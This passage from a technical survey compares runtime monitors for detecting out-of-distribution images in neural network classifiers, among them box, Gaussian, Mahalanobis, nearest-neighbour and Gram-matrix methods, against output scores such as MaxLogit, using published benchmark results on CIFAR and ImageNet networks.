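Cheng also allows more than one bit per neuron, so that two bits can record which of four intervals an activation falls in. This keeps some information about strength, but Hamming distance no longer reflects how far apart two activations are. Moving from the second interval (01) to the third (10) changes two bits, while moving from the second to the fourth (11) changes only one.

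### Clusters and fewer neurons

Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) combine the two approaches in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*. They cluster the activations of each class, as the box monitor does, and then compute a Gaussian range for every neuron within each cluster. The monitor assigns a new picture to the nearest cluster and uses that cluster's ranges for the vote.

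They tested it on a CIFAR-10 network, with thresholds chosen to pass 90% of correctly classified familiar images. The table shows the share of images flagged, counting only images that the network got wrong:

| Monitor | Traffic signs | Textures | CIFAR-100 | Misclassified CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, as in 2021 | 19% | 4% | 8% | 10.8% |
| Gaussian, last hidden layer, no clusters | 19% | 4% | 3% | 5.2% |
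| Same layer, three clusters | 39% | 15% | 20% | 21.7% |
| Same, with a quarter of the neurons | 36% | 21% | 12% | 19.6% |

Clustering helped on every set, but the results were still weak. Flagging 10% of all images at random would catch about 10% of each set, so the older monitor did worse than chance on textures and CIFAR-100. On the same network, a monitor based on Mahalanobis distance flagged 57% of the traffic signs and 25% of the CIFAR-100 images.

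Monitoring only the most influential quarter of the neurons reduced computation with little loss in detection on most datasets, though CIFAR-100 detection fell from 20% to 12%. Whether the monitor read the values before or after the ReLU step mattered much more. After ReLU, the best clustered version flagged only 3% of the traffic signs, compared with 39% before it. ReLU turns all negative values into zero, and the size of those values apparently provides much of the information useful for detection.

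### Binary patterns on larger networks

Most of these tests use small networks with layers of a few dozen neurons. A convolutional layer in a larger network has hundreds of channels, each a grid of activations. *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns* (Olber, Radlak and colleagues, 2022) keeps only the largest activation in each channel. It then sets the channel to 1 if this value exceeds a chosen percentile and to 0 otherwise, so a layer with 512 channels gives a string of 512 bits.

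They also replace the decision diagram with a direct search, in which a graphics processor compares the new string with every stored one. The score is the Hamming distance to the nearest stored string. The check took 8 milliseconds per image on VGG-16, an older large network, and 15 on ResNet-50. Unlike a decision diagram lookup, the search needs more computation as the number of stored patterns grows.

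The distance also provides a graded score, which makes a monitor easier to compare with MaxLogit. A monitor that only accepts or rejects has one detection rate and one false alarm rate, so it has a single point on the ROC curve and no AUROC. The number of votes in a Gaussian monitor can serve as a graded score, and so can the factor by which a box would have to grow to include the picture. That factor is 3 for the example at (3, 2.5).

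Olber and colleagues tried two ways of combining layers. One sums the scaled distances into a graded score. The other takes a vote across layers on whether to raise an alarm, so it again has no AUROC. On VGG-16 the vote had the highest accuracy, 83.3% against 82.2% for the best sum, while on ResNet-50 the sum was slightly better.

No layer was always best, so they chose the layers and percentiles using a validation set of unfamiliar images, different from the test images. This is fairer than tuning on the test images, but setting up the monitor still requires examples of unfamiliar inputs. The networks were large, but the datasets were small ones such as MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

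In *Neuron Activation Coverage*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) replace the on-off state with a graded one that combines a neuron's output with its influence on the network's decision. They then measure how well familiar data cover each state. They apply the method to ImageNet-1K.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) uses on-off patterns to check neural network controllers rather than to detect unfamiliar inputs. Such a controller may come with a certificate, a function meant to show that the system stays safe. The certificate is often a neural network too, so it also needs checking. A ReLU network is linear within each region of inputs that share an on-off pattern, which makes it much easier to analyse there. The monitor therefore verifies the certificate region by region as the system reaches new states. In a simulated satellite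 rendezvous, this took little extra computation.

*Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) replaces explicit ranges with a second network, trained to recognise failures from activations at several points in the classifier. This monitor takes 15 milliseconds per image, and its parameters occupy 5.2 MB. An engineer can no longer see which limit an image broke, and the monitor has no built-in guarantee that it will accept its own training images.

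## How do monitors that measure distance in activation space work?

Box monitors check each neuron separately, but many monitors from machine learning use combinations of activations. Most of these treat a picture's features as a point in space and measure its distance from the points of familiar pictures.

### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, run the N training images through the finished classifier and record their features. They compute the mean μ_c of each class c and a single covariance matrix C for all classes:

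C = (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − μ_yᵢ)(zᵢ − μ_yᵢ)ᵀ

where yᵢ is the class of image i. The matrix describes how much each feature varies around its class mean and which features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a new picture to class c, and the resulting score, are

D_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

s(x) = −min_c D_c(z)

Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0) and two uncorrelated features with variances 1 and 0.01. The point (2, 0) has a squared distance of 2²/1 = 4, and the point (0, 1) has a squared distance of 1²/0.01 = 100. With an ordinary ruler (0, 1) is the closer of the two, but familiar pictures hardly ever vary in that direction. If the features are correlated, the same sum works along the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions in which the features vary independently:

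D_c(z) = Σ_d l_d² / λ_d

Here l_d is how far the picture lies from the class mean along direction d, and λ_d is the variance in that direction.

Lee and colleagues justify the method by noting that if the features of every class are Gaussian with the same covariance, the class probabilities take exactly the form of a softmax classifier. They infer that the features of a trained softmax classifier might be Gaussian too. This inference is weak because other distributions also lead to softmax probabilities. However, they show that assigning each picture to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance is about as accurate as using the softmax classifier.

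On a CIFAR-10 network with images of house numbers as OOD inputs, the distance had an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for MSP. A small ODIN-style change to the pixels, made in the direction that reduces the distance, raised the distance's AUROC to 98.3%.

### Directions that help and directions that add noise

Dividing by small variances gives a lot of weight to directions that matter little for classification. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that these directions can provide most of the signal for detection. In a CIFAR-10 network with a 512-dimensional feature space, the nine directions with the highest variance classified images with 94.1% accuracy, the same as all 512, while the other 503 gave only 20.5%. Yet those 503 detected images of house numbers as out-of-distribution with an AUROC of 93.9%, also the same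 as all 512. The detection results are for a version that ignores the classes and measures distance from the overall mean, which worked as well as the original.

MaxLogit has little access to these directions, but they don't help with every kind of unfamiliar image. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) tested a CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10 images. The CIFAR-10 images lay further out than familiar ones in the 120 directions with the most variance. The two groups looked alike in the remaining directions, so including those distances in the total made the difference harder to detect.

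Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance D₀ to a single Gaussian fitted to all training images regardless of class:

s(x) = −min_c [D_c(z) − D₀(z)]

Suppose two equally common classes have means at (5, 0) and (−5, 0), each with a variance of 1 in both directions. The variance of the combined data is 26 in the first direction, because it includes the gap between the classes, and 1 in the second.

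| Picture | Features | Distance to nearest class | Background distance D₀ | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, with an odd background | (5, 3) | 9 | 9.96 | −0.96 |
| Unfamiliar, between the classes | (2, 0) | 9 | 0.15 | 8.85 |
| Unfamiliar, far out in the shared direction | (5, 10) | 100 | 100.96 | −0.96 |

Relative Mahalanobis distance can separate the first two pictures, which plain Mahalanobis distance can't. But it fails completely on the third, because it cancels any departure in a direction that doesn't distinguish the classes. Kamoi and Kobayashi's house-number images stood out in low-variance directions of this kind, so the relative version may miss some plainly different inputs that the plain version would detect.

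On the CIFAR-100 network, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0%, though MSP reached 80.1%. On a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the relative distance lowered the AUROC from 94.4% to 93.1%. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had removed most of the uninformative directions. The relative distance was also steadier during training. On a classifier of DNA sequences, the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 66.2% to 53.1% as training continued and accuracy improved, while that of the relative distance ended at 69.0%.

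Another fix for Mahalanobis distance changes the covariance estimate. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that this raised the average near-OOD AUROC on ResNet-18 networks from 68.8% with plain Mahalanobis distance to 79.8%.

### Inverting the covariance matrix

Small variances also make the calculation unstable. In the earlier box example, the three training pictures had activations (1, 2), (1.5, 2.5) and (2, 3), which lie on a line. The variance perpendicular to that line is zero, so the covariance matrix has no inverse.

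A covariance matrix estimated from fewer images than features has no inverse. ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, but ImageNet-1K has only about 1,300 training images per class, so a separate matrix for each class could not be inverted. Sharing one matrix across all classes solves this problem but assumes that they are all spread out in the same way.

An invertible covariance matrix can still be inaccurate. If the true variance of 0.01 in the first example is estimated as 0.005, the squared distance of (0, 1) doubles from 100 to 200. Underestimating the variance of 1 by the same amount raises the squared distance of (2, 0) only from 4 to 4.02. Such errors grow with the number of features d relative to the number of images n. For Gaussian data whose true variances are all equal, the smallest estimated variance is about (1 − √(d/n))² times the true value, according to random matrix theory. With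 2,048 features, that factor is 0.91 for a million images but 0.30 for ten thousand, so with ten thousand images the inverse gives some directions more than three times their proper weight.

In real networks, a few directions hold nearly all the variance and the rest have almost none. Rounding errors then also matter, which is consistent with the "not a number" errors that Hendrycks and colleagues ran into. An engineer can stabilise the inverse by adding a small constant to every variance. Adding 0.01 in the example leaves the distance of (2, 0) almost unchanged and halves that of (0, 1). But this makes the low-variance directions count for less, and they may be the most informative ones.

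*CORE* attributes the failures of Mahalanobis distance to "covariance collapse" in high dimensions. A better-tested explanation is that the lengths of the feature vectors vary too much.

### Normalising the length of the features

Nearly all vectors drawn from a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution have almost the same length. With 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, the length is about 32, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. Müller and Hein, who proposed *Mahalanobis++*, found that the lengths of feature vectors in many ImageNet networks vary far more than a Gaussian model allows, both within classes and between them.

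Feature vectors from familiar inputs vary widely in length, which inflates the shared covariance and makes short vectors look normal. Suppose one feature averages 10 on a familiar class, with a standard deviation of 5 because of this variation. A plain black image that gives a value of 2 is then only 1.6 standard deviations from the mean. Synthetic images with little variation often produce short feature vectors like this.

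*Mahalanobis++* divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖

Normalising feature lengths reduced the average FPR95, here the share of OOD inputs missed, from 42.5% to 34.9% across 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD sets. It helped on 41 of the networks. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers whose feature lengths were already close to what the Gaussian model predicts, which supports the explanation that normalising helps by correcting lengths that don't fit the model. Three networks were also tested on 17 kinds of synthetic image. The plain distance had an FPR95 of at least 10% on 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 kinds, while the normalised distance stayed below 10% on all of them. The drawback is that normalising discards whatever the length reveals about how familiar an input is.

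Some papers call the normalised version MDS++. *CORE* credits it to Ren and colleagues, but they proposed the relative distance. The combination of normalised features and Mahalanobis distance goes back at least to SSD+, a 2021 method for networks trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls related images together in feature space and pushes others apart. Müller and Hein showed that the combination also works post hoc on ordinary networks trained without normalised features.

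### Nearest neighbours

A class whose features form a crescent or two separate clumps doesn't fit a Gaussian, and its mean may lie where there are no training images at all. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid assuming any shape. They store the normalised features of the training images. For a new picture, they calculate the distance to every stored point, sort the distances, and use the k-th smallest, r_k, as the measure of unfamiliarity:

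s(x) = −r_k(ẑ)

Distance monitors also need normalised features. The clear cat and the faint cat from the earlier example, at (8, 1) and (4, 0.5), are 4.03 apart but become identical when scaled to the same length. Without normalisation, two long feature vectors from familiar inputs can be further apart than a short vector from an unfamiliar input is from either of them. On an ImageNet-1K network, normalising reduced the FPR95 by 61 percentage points.

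If k is 1, a single odd training image can make an unfamiliar image look normal. Sun and colleagues used validation data to choose a k of 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet-1K. The last value is close to the number of training images in a class, so an image gets a high score only if most of a class's training images are nearby. When they stored only 1% of the ImageNet images, the best k fell to 10.

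The distance r_k can also be used to estimate the density of familiar features around the picture. For n stored points with d features on the unit sphere, the estimated density is proportional to k/(n·r_k^(d−1)). Sun and colleagues use this to prove that a threshold on r_k matches the best possible decision based on the estimated density. The proof assumes that unfamiliar features are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense regions. Near-OOD pictures probably violate this assumption because they tend to cluster near the classes they resemble.

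Neither nearest-neighbour distance nor Mahalanobis distance is better in general. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average FPR95 was 29.2% for nearest neighbours and 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance. But Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five OOD sets, including house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%), and far worse on the other two. Only the nearest-neighbour method used normalised features in this comparison. When Müller and Hein normalised the features for both methods, Mahalanobis distance had the lower average on their 44 networks, 34.9% against 48.9%. On a contrastively trained ImageNet-1K network, however, Sun and colleagues measured 38.5% for nearest neighbours and 63.2% for SSD+, which uses Mahalanobis distance.

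Nearest-neighbour detectors need much more memory than Mahalanobis detectors. Storing 2,048 features for each of the 1.28 million ImageNet-1K training images takes about 10 GB, while storing the class means and covariance matrix takes about 25 MB. Speed is less of a problem. With an efficient search program, Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector took 10.3 milliseconds per image, including the time to run the network, compared with 35.8 for their Mahalanobis detector.

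### Hubness

In high-dimensional data, some stored points are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. *scikit-hubness* (2019), a software package for studying this effect, calls these points hubs, and calls points that are not among the nearest neighbours of any other point antihubs. To measure hubness, a researcher counts how often each point appears in the other points' lists of k nearest neighbours. The average count is always k, so if some points appear far more often, others must appear less often. According to *GICDM* (2026), the most frequent 1% of points in Gaussian data become more over-represented, and the share of antihubs grows, as dimension increases.

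Hubs arise because some points are closer to everything. The average squared distance from a random picture q to a stored point x is

average of ‖q − x‖² = average of ‖q − m‖² + ‖x − m‖²

where m is the mean of the pictures. The first term is the same for every stored point, so the points nearest the mean have an advantage with all pictures at once. *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) explains that this advantage grows with the number of dimensions. Normalising the lengths doesn't remove it unless the normalised features happen to average to zero, because the formula still favours points that lie in the direction of the mean.

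A hub can make an unfamiliar picture look familiar by being close to it. A few hubs have little effect when k is 1,000, since the score depends on the thousandth neighbour, but ten are enough to distort the score when k is 10. *CORE* attributes a nearest-neighbour AUROC of 36% on a vision transformer to hubness. That monitor stored only about 1% of the training images, and the method's average on the same network was far better with all of them, so the small sample may be part of the cause. Counting how often the same stored images appear among the neighbours of the missed pictures would test the hubness explanation directly.

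### Gram matrices

Penultimate features usually measure how strongly each pattern appears in a picture, averaged over all positions. Suppose one channel responds to stripes and another to fur. A picture of striped fur and a picture of a plain dog next to a striped shirt could produce the same average in each channel, although the stripes and fur coincide only in the first picture.

Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, measure such coincidences. They write the activations of a layer as a matrix F with one row per channel and one column per position, and compute the Gram matrix

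G = F Fᵀ

Each entry in a Gram matrix is calculated by multiplying two channels' activations at every position and adding up the results. For example, if the channels for stripes and fur both have activations of (1, 0) across two positions, their entry is 1. If the fur channel has activations of (0, 1) instead, the entry is 0. Sastry and Oore also raise the activations to powers from 1 to 10 before multiplying, then take the corresponding root of the result. High powers give more weight to the strongest activations, and they improved detection, though most of the benefit came by the fourth power.

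For each class, the monitor stores the smallest and largest value of every entry over the training images, as a box monitor does for single neurons. It then measures how far a new image's values fall outside this range. If the range is 2 to 4, a value of 5 gives a deviation of (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25. The monitor adds up the deviations in each layer, divides by that layer's average deviation on held-out familiar images, and sums the results over the layers. A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries per power, but storing only the sum of each row instead changed the results by less than half a point.

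On a network trained on CIFAR-10, Sastry and Oore's method detected 97.6% of house-number images when 95% of familiar images passed. A multi-layer Mahalanobis detector tuned on a sample of house-number images detected 87.8%. When the network was trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 images, Sastry and Oore's method detected 85.8% and the Mahalanobis detector 98.4%. Sastry and Oore also report that their method works badly on near-OOD images, such as CIFAR-100 images given to a CIFAR-10 network.

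### Which layer to read

MaxLogit uses only the network's final outputs, but a monitor can use any layer, and researchers disagree about which is best. In Lee and colleagues' tests, early layers often beat the final features. Combining the scores from all layers in a weighted sum, with weights fitted on validation samples, raised their AUROC on house numbers from 93.9% to 98.4%. Sastry and Oore also found the lower layers more informative for Gram matrices.

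The fitted weights may not work as well on other inputs. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested the combined Mahalanobis method on a CIFAR-100 network, with Tiny ImageNet as the OOD data. Its AUROC was 97.4% when it was fitted to the same kind of OOD data and 71.9% when that data was unseen. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2025) reports even more uneven results for a multi-layer Mahalanobis method on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 99.2% on handwritten digits, 52.5% on textures and 60.4% on near-OOD images.

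The best layer depends on what is unusual about the picture. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, trained networks to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. One network never saw a pacemaker in training, and another never saw a female patient. The table gives the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet-18 for detecting these unseen groups:

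| Layers used | Pacemakers | Female patients |
|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| All layers, equal weights | 64.5% | 64.3% |
| All except the last hidden layer | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| Best layer, chosen with hindsight | 75.1% | 72.2% |

The best layer differed between the two groups, and large grey squares added to the X-rays were easiest to detect even earlier in the network. Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore suggest running several detectors at different depths and raising an alarm if any of them fires. This makes false alarms more common. If four independent detectors each wrongly flag 5% of familiar pictures, together they flag about 19%.

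These X-rays would usually be classed as covariate shift, though, because a patient with a pacemaker still either has fluid around the lungs or doesn't. The results show that earlier layers are good at detecting changes in appearance, which a monitor for new classes should ignore.

Guglielmo and Masana computed an energy score from the activations of each layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Later layers were usually best for detecting new classes, while several early layers did well on blur and other corruptions. Choosing the best layer for each OOD set raised the near-OOD AUROC from 87.6% to 90.3%, but this required knowing the right answers, including whether high or low energy indicated an unfamiliar input at that layer.

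In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) compared layers in larger pre-trained networks and found that the final layer was usually the best single layer for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Averaging the scores from a few layers helped CLIP most and made little difference to vision transformers trained on class labels. They measured softmax confidence by passing each layer's activations through the network's final output stage, which was never trained on activations from early layers. The results may therefore underestimate how well a distance-based monitor would work on those layers.

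### Compact groups

All these monitors assume that familiar pictures form compact groups in activation space and that unfamiliar ones fall outside them. Training can make the groups more compact. When Sun and colleagues replaced the ordinary training loss on CIFAR-10 with a contrastive loss that uses the class labels, the nearest-neighbour method's average FPR95 fell from 29.2% to 11.1%.

How well the method works also depends on the unfamiliar pictures. On the same contrastively trained network, it missed 38.8% of CIFAR-100 images, whose classes resemble those of CIFAR-10. Tighter groups don't help if the network places a new object inside one of them. When an unfamiliar picture and a familiar one have nearly identical penultimate features, neither MaxLogit nor any distance measured at that layer can separate them. A monitor on an earlier layer might still detect a difference.

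## Which signal does better on standard image benchmarks, and does the answer depend on the network?

A fair comparison tests every detector on the same network and images, with an equal opportunity to tune each one's settings. Published results seldom meet these conditions. Zhang and colleagues charted the tests used in more than a hundred recent papers and found no consistent choice of datasets, so for OpenOOD v1.5 they fixed the datasets and ran the methods themselves.

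### OpenOOD's common test

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K) and averaged the results. For ImageNet-1K they used a pretrained ResNet-50 from torchvision, a public model library, so those results come from a single network.

Many detectors have settings, such as the number of neighbours k, which the benchmark selects automatically by AUROC on separate validation images. For ImageNet-1K, these are 5,000 familiar images and 1,763 unfamiliar ones from OpenImage-O. The rest of OpenImage-O is one of the test sets, so methods with settings to tune may gain a little over MaxLogit, which has none.

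The table gives AUROC in percent. The last three methods are hybrids. ViM adds to the energy score a measure of how much of a picture's features lies in directions that are rare among familiar pictures. ReAct and ASH alter the features before computing the energy score.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 | 85.2 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
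| MaxLogit | 76.5 | 89.6 | 87.5 | 91.1 |
| Energy score | 75.9 | 89.5 | 87.6 | 91.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4 | 74.3 | 84.2 | 89.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 77.0 | 86.4 | 89.8 | 92.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 93.0 |
| ViM | 72.1 | 92.7 | 88.7 | 93.5 |
| ReAct | 77.4 | 93.7 | 87.1 | 90.4 |
| ASH | 78.2 | 95.7 | 75.3 | 78.5 |

On ImageNet-1K, MaxLogit and the better activation monitors perform similarly. Relative Mahalanobis distance beats MaxLogit by half a point on near-OOD images but trails it by three on far-OOD images. The nearest-neighbour monitor is slightly better than MaxLogit on the far sets but more than five points worse on the near sets. The choice of monitor matters far more than the choice between monitors and output scores, since plain Mahalanobis distance is barely better than chance on the near sets.

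On CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours outperform MaxLogit by three points on near-OOD images and two on far-OOD images. The near-OOD lead is much larger than the standard deviation between training runs, which was about 0.5 points for MaxLogit and 0.2 for nearest neighbours. The far-OOD lead is less certain because MaxLogit varied by 0.9 points on those images.

The near-OOD lead of nearest neighbours disappears on ImageNet-200, although the network is again a ResNet-18. MaxLogit reached 82.9% on the near sets and nearest neighbours 81.6%, while nearest neighbours kept a two-point lead on the far sets. The dataset can therefore change which signal does better even when the type of network stays the same. It also changes the order of MSP and MaxLogit. MSP was 0.4 points ahead on ImageNet-200's near sets, so MaxLogit's lead of about half a point on a single ImageNet-1K network is hard to rely on.

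Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every benchmark. The clearest example is ASH, which is the best of these nine detectors on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10.

### Time and memory

Zhang and colleagues also timed the methods on batches of 200 images with a ResNet-50. MSP, MaxLogit and ReAct added little to the network's own running time. Other methods, including nearest neighbours and ASH, could increase it by orders of magnitude.

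*CORE*, a paper from March 2026, reports the time and storage needed for the scoring step alone, also on a ResNet-50. MSP and the energy score took under 0.001 milliseconds per image and stored nothing. Mahalanobis distance took about 0.01 milliseconds and 32 MB, and nearest neighbours took 0.34 milliseconds and 105 MB.

Those 105 MB hold only about 1% of the ImageNet-1K training images. Comparing each new picture with every image in the full set would take about a hundred times as long, or 34 milliseconds, although the efficient search program used by Sun and colleagues saves much of that time. ASH took under 0.001 milliseconds in these tests, so its slowness in OpenOOD may come from the implementation.

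### Five classifiers

OpenOOD's main ImageNet-1K results cover one network. *CORE* compares its own method with 16 existing ones on five networks. Three are convolutional networks, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. The other two, a ViT-B and a Swin-B, are vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K. Each figure below is the average AUROC over eight OOD sets, in percent. MDS++ is Mahalanobis distance on features scaled to the same length.

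| Detector | ResNet-18 | WideResNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | Swin-B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.2 | 74.4 | 78.8 | 79.9 | 85.0 | 79.2 |
| MaxLogit | 80.2 | 77.2 | 82.2 | 80.4 | 85.2 | 81.0 |
| Energy score | 80.3 | 77.2 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 84.0 | 80.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 81.5 | 80.8 | 73.0 | 44.8 | 83.6 | 72.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 66.3 | 77.5 | 63.6 | 77.2 | 87.9 | 74.5 |
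| MDS++ | 81.1 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 89.3 | 83.6 |
| ViM | 80.3 | 78.5 | 82.4 | 77.4 | 89.6 | 81.6 |
| ReAct | 80.4 | 75.9 | 86.2 | 81.8 | 86.7 | 82.2 |
| ASH | 80.8 | 77.4 | 83.7 | 36.8 | 53.4 | 66.4 |

MaxLogit scores between 77% and 85% on all five classifiers. Nearest neighbours and ASH do well on some classifiers but fall below 50% on the ViT-B, where they tend to rate unfamiliar pictures as more familiar than ImageNet pictures. MDS++ scores higher than MaxLogit on every classifier, though by only 0.3 points on the ResNet-50.

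The researchers were also testing their own method, which combines the energy score with information from the features and had the highest mean, 84.9%. They say it also has the best worst case, but in their table its lowest average is 80.8%, slightly below the 80.9% for MDS++. They had no such stake in whether MaxLogit or MDS++ did better, so that comparison is more neutral.

### Do the failures hold up?

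For the ImageNet-1K classifiers, *CORE* gave the activation monitors only about 13 training images per class in the main comparison. A separate test varied that amount, with these average AUROCs:

| Detector | Training images used | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 1% | 73.0 | 44.8 | 83.6 |
| | 10% | 73.3 | 37.0 | 71.4 |
| | 100% | 79.5 | 77.8 | 85.9 |
| MDS++ | 1% | 82.5 | 84.1 | 89.3 |
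| | 10% | 83.9 | 84.8 | 90.1 |
| | 100% | 83.9 | 84.8 | 90.2 |
| MaxLogit | none | 82.2 | 80.4 | 85.2 |

With all the training images, nearest neighbours reach 77.8% on the ViT-B, which is under three points below MaxLogit instead of 36. Their mean over the three ImageNet-1K classifiers becomes 81.1%, against 82.6% for MaxLogit and 86.3% for MDS++. Over all five classifiers, nearest neighbours average 81.1% and MaxLogit 81.0%, so the eight-point gap in the main table came from the small sample.

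A shortage of images can't fully explain this, though, because results on both transformers were worse with 10% of the images than with 1%. The best k depends on how many images the monitor stores, so an unsuitable k may have contributed.

The *CORE* results can also be checked against OpenOOD, because both papers tested a torchvision ResNet-50 on SSB-hard, NINCO, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. On these five sets, grouped as in OpenOOD, MaxLogit averages 75.5% near and 88.2% far in *CORE*, about a point below OpenOOD's figures. The *CORE* results for plain Mahalanobis distance are also within three points of OpenOOD's. But nearest neighbours reach only 54.8% near and 82.7% far in *CORE* with the small sample, compared with 71.1% and 90.2% in OpenOOD.

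ASH fails for a different reason, since it stores no training images. It sets the lowest activations to zero. In a ResNet-50, the ReLU step has already turned negative values into zero, so ASH removes little information. A transformer's last features include both positive and negative values, and a strongly negative value can carry as much information as a positive one. Zhang and colleagues also found that ASH did much worse on transformers than on a ResNet-50, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one set of experiments.

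They report the same problem for ReAct. In the *CORE* tests, ReAct was also weaker on the ViT-B than on the ResNet-50, but it still beat MaxLogit on the ViT-B. The two papers used different ViT-B weights, so the network's training may matter as well as its design.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Results differ between near-OOD and far-OOD images, which an average over eight OOD sets doesn't show. The next table breaks down the *CORE* results for MaxLogit and MDS++ with the small calibration sample. The last column is the average over Places, SUN, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

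| Classifier | Detector | SSB-hard | NINCO | ImageNet-O | Five far sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | MaxLogit | 70.7 | 80.3 | 74.9 | 86.3 |
| | MDS++ | 59.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 | 85.7 |
| ViT-B | MaxLogit | 71.0 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| | MDS++ | 71.0 | 84.5 | 85.5 | 86.3 |
| Swin-B | MaxLogit | 78.8 | 85.9 | 82.5 | 86.9 |
| | MDS++ | 79.9 | 90.9 | 93.3 | 90.0 |

ImageNet-O is a poor test here because, as Bitterwolf and colleagues explain, its makers chose images that a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes classified with high confidence. This puts output scores at a disadvantage, most of all on another ResNet-50. Without ImageNet-O, MaxLogit leads MDS++ by 83.2% to 80.7% on the ResNet-50, but MDS++ still leads by more than three points on the two transformers.

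On near-OOD images, MaxLogit does better than MDS++ with both CIFAR-100 classifiers, which are convolutional, as it does with the ResNet-50. With the ResNet-18, MaxLogit had an AUROC of 79.3% on CIFAR-10 images, compared with 71.6% for MDS++. MDS++ did better on the six far-OOD sets, averaging 83.8% compared with 80.3% for MaxLogit.

On these convolutional networks, MaxLogit is better at detecting new classes that resemble known ones, while the best monitor is often better at detecting images that look clearly different. On the transformers, the monitor matches or beats MaxLogit on both kinds of input.

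*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) offers a possible reason for the first pattern. It splits the features into directions that strongly affect the logits and directions that barely affect them. The directions with little effect detected far-OOD inputs better than the full features did. For near-OOD inputs, methods such as ASH improved when they used only the directions with a strong effect. MaxLogit barely depends on the directions with little effect, while a Mahalanobis distance gives them a lot of weight. Ren and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning removes many uninformative directions from a vision transformer, which could explain why a Mahalanobis distance does better on that network.

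Which signal leads on transformers also depends on the measure. MaxLogit had a slightly better (lower) FPR95 than MDS++ on both networks, at 61.0% against 63.6% on the ViT-B and 44.8% against 45.0% on the Swin-B. MDS++ orders random pairs of pictures better, but it makes about as many errors as MaxLogit at the FPR95 threshold.

An earlier comparison by Bitterwolf and colleagues had a similar result. They tested eleven methods on 26 ImageNet-1K networks, using NINCO as the OOD set. On all but one network, the best method used the penultimate features. Counting the best methods somewhat favours this group, because it included seven of the eleven methods and the other four were output scores. The best combination was plain Mahalanobis distance on a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but on other networks this distance often did worse than other methods. Relative Mahalanobis distance was more consistent,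 and was the best method or close to it on most networks.

MaxLogit also clearly beat MSP on that ViT. Its gain came from the easier NINCO classes, and on the hardest ones it did no better than MSP. Nearest neighbours did much worse than MSP, and they also performed poorly on a transformer in the *CORE* paper's small sample.

### Training recipes and pre-trained features

The best detector can differ between two networks with the same design. When torchvision replaced its model weights with more accurate ones, out-of-distribution detection got significantly worse. Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, attribute this to the training recipes, which they say changed the largest logits on familiar and unfamiliar images. Comparing two published ResNet-50 results therefore requires knowing which weights each used.

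Training with AugMix, which mixes several distorted versions of each picture, also improves detection. Zhang and colleagues found that it raised a ResNet-50's near-OOD AUROC from 76.0% to 77.5% with MSP and from 78.2% to 82.2% with ASH. ASH's gain of 4.0 points is larger than its original 2.2-point lead over MSP.

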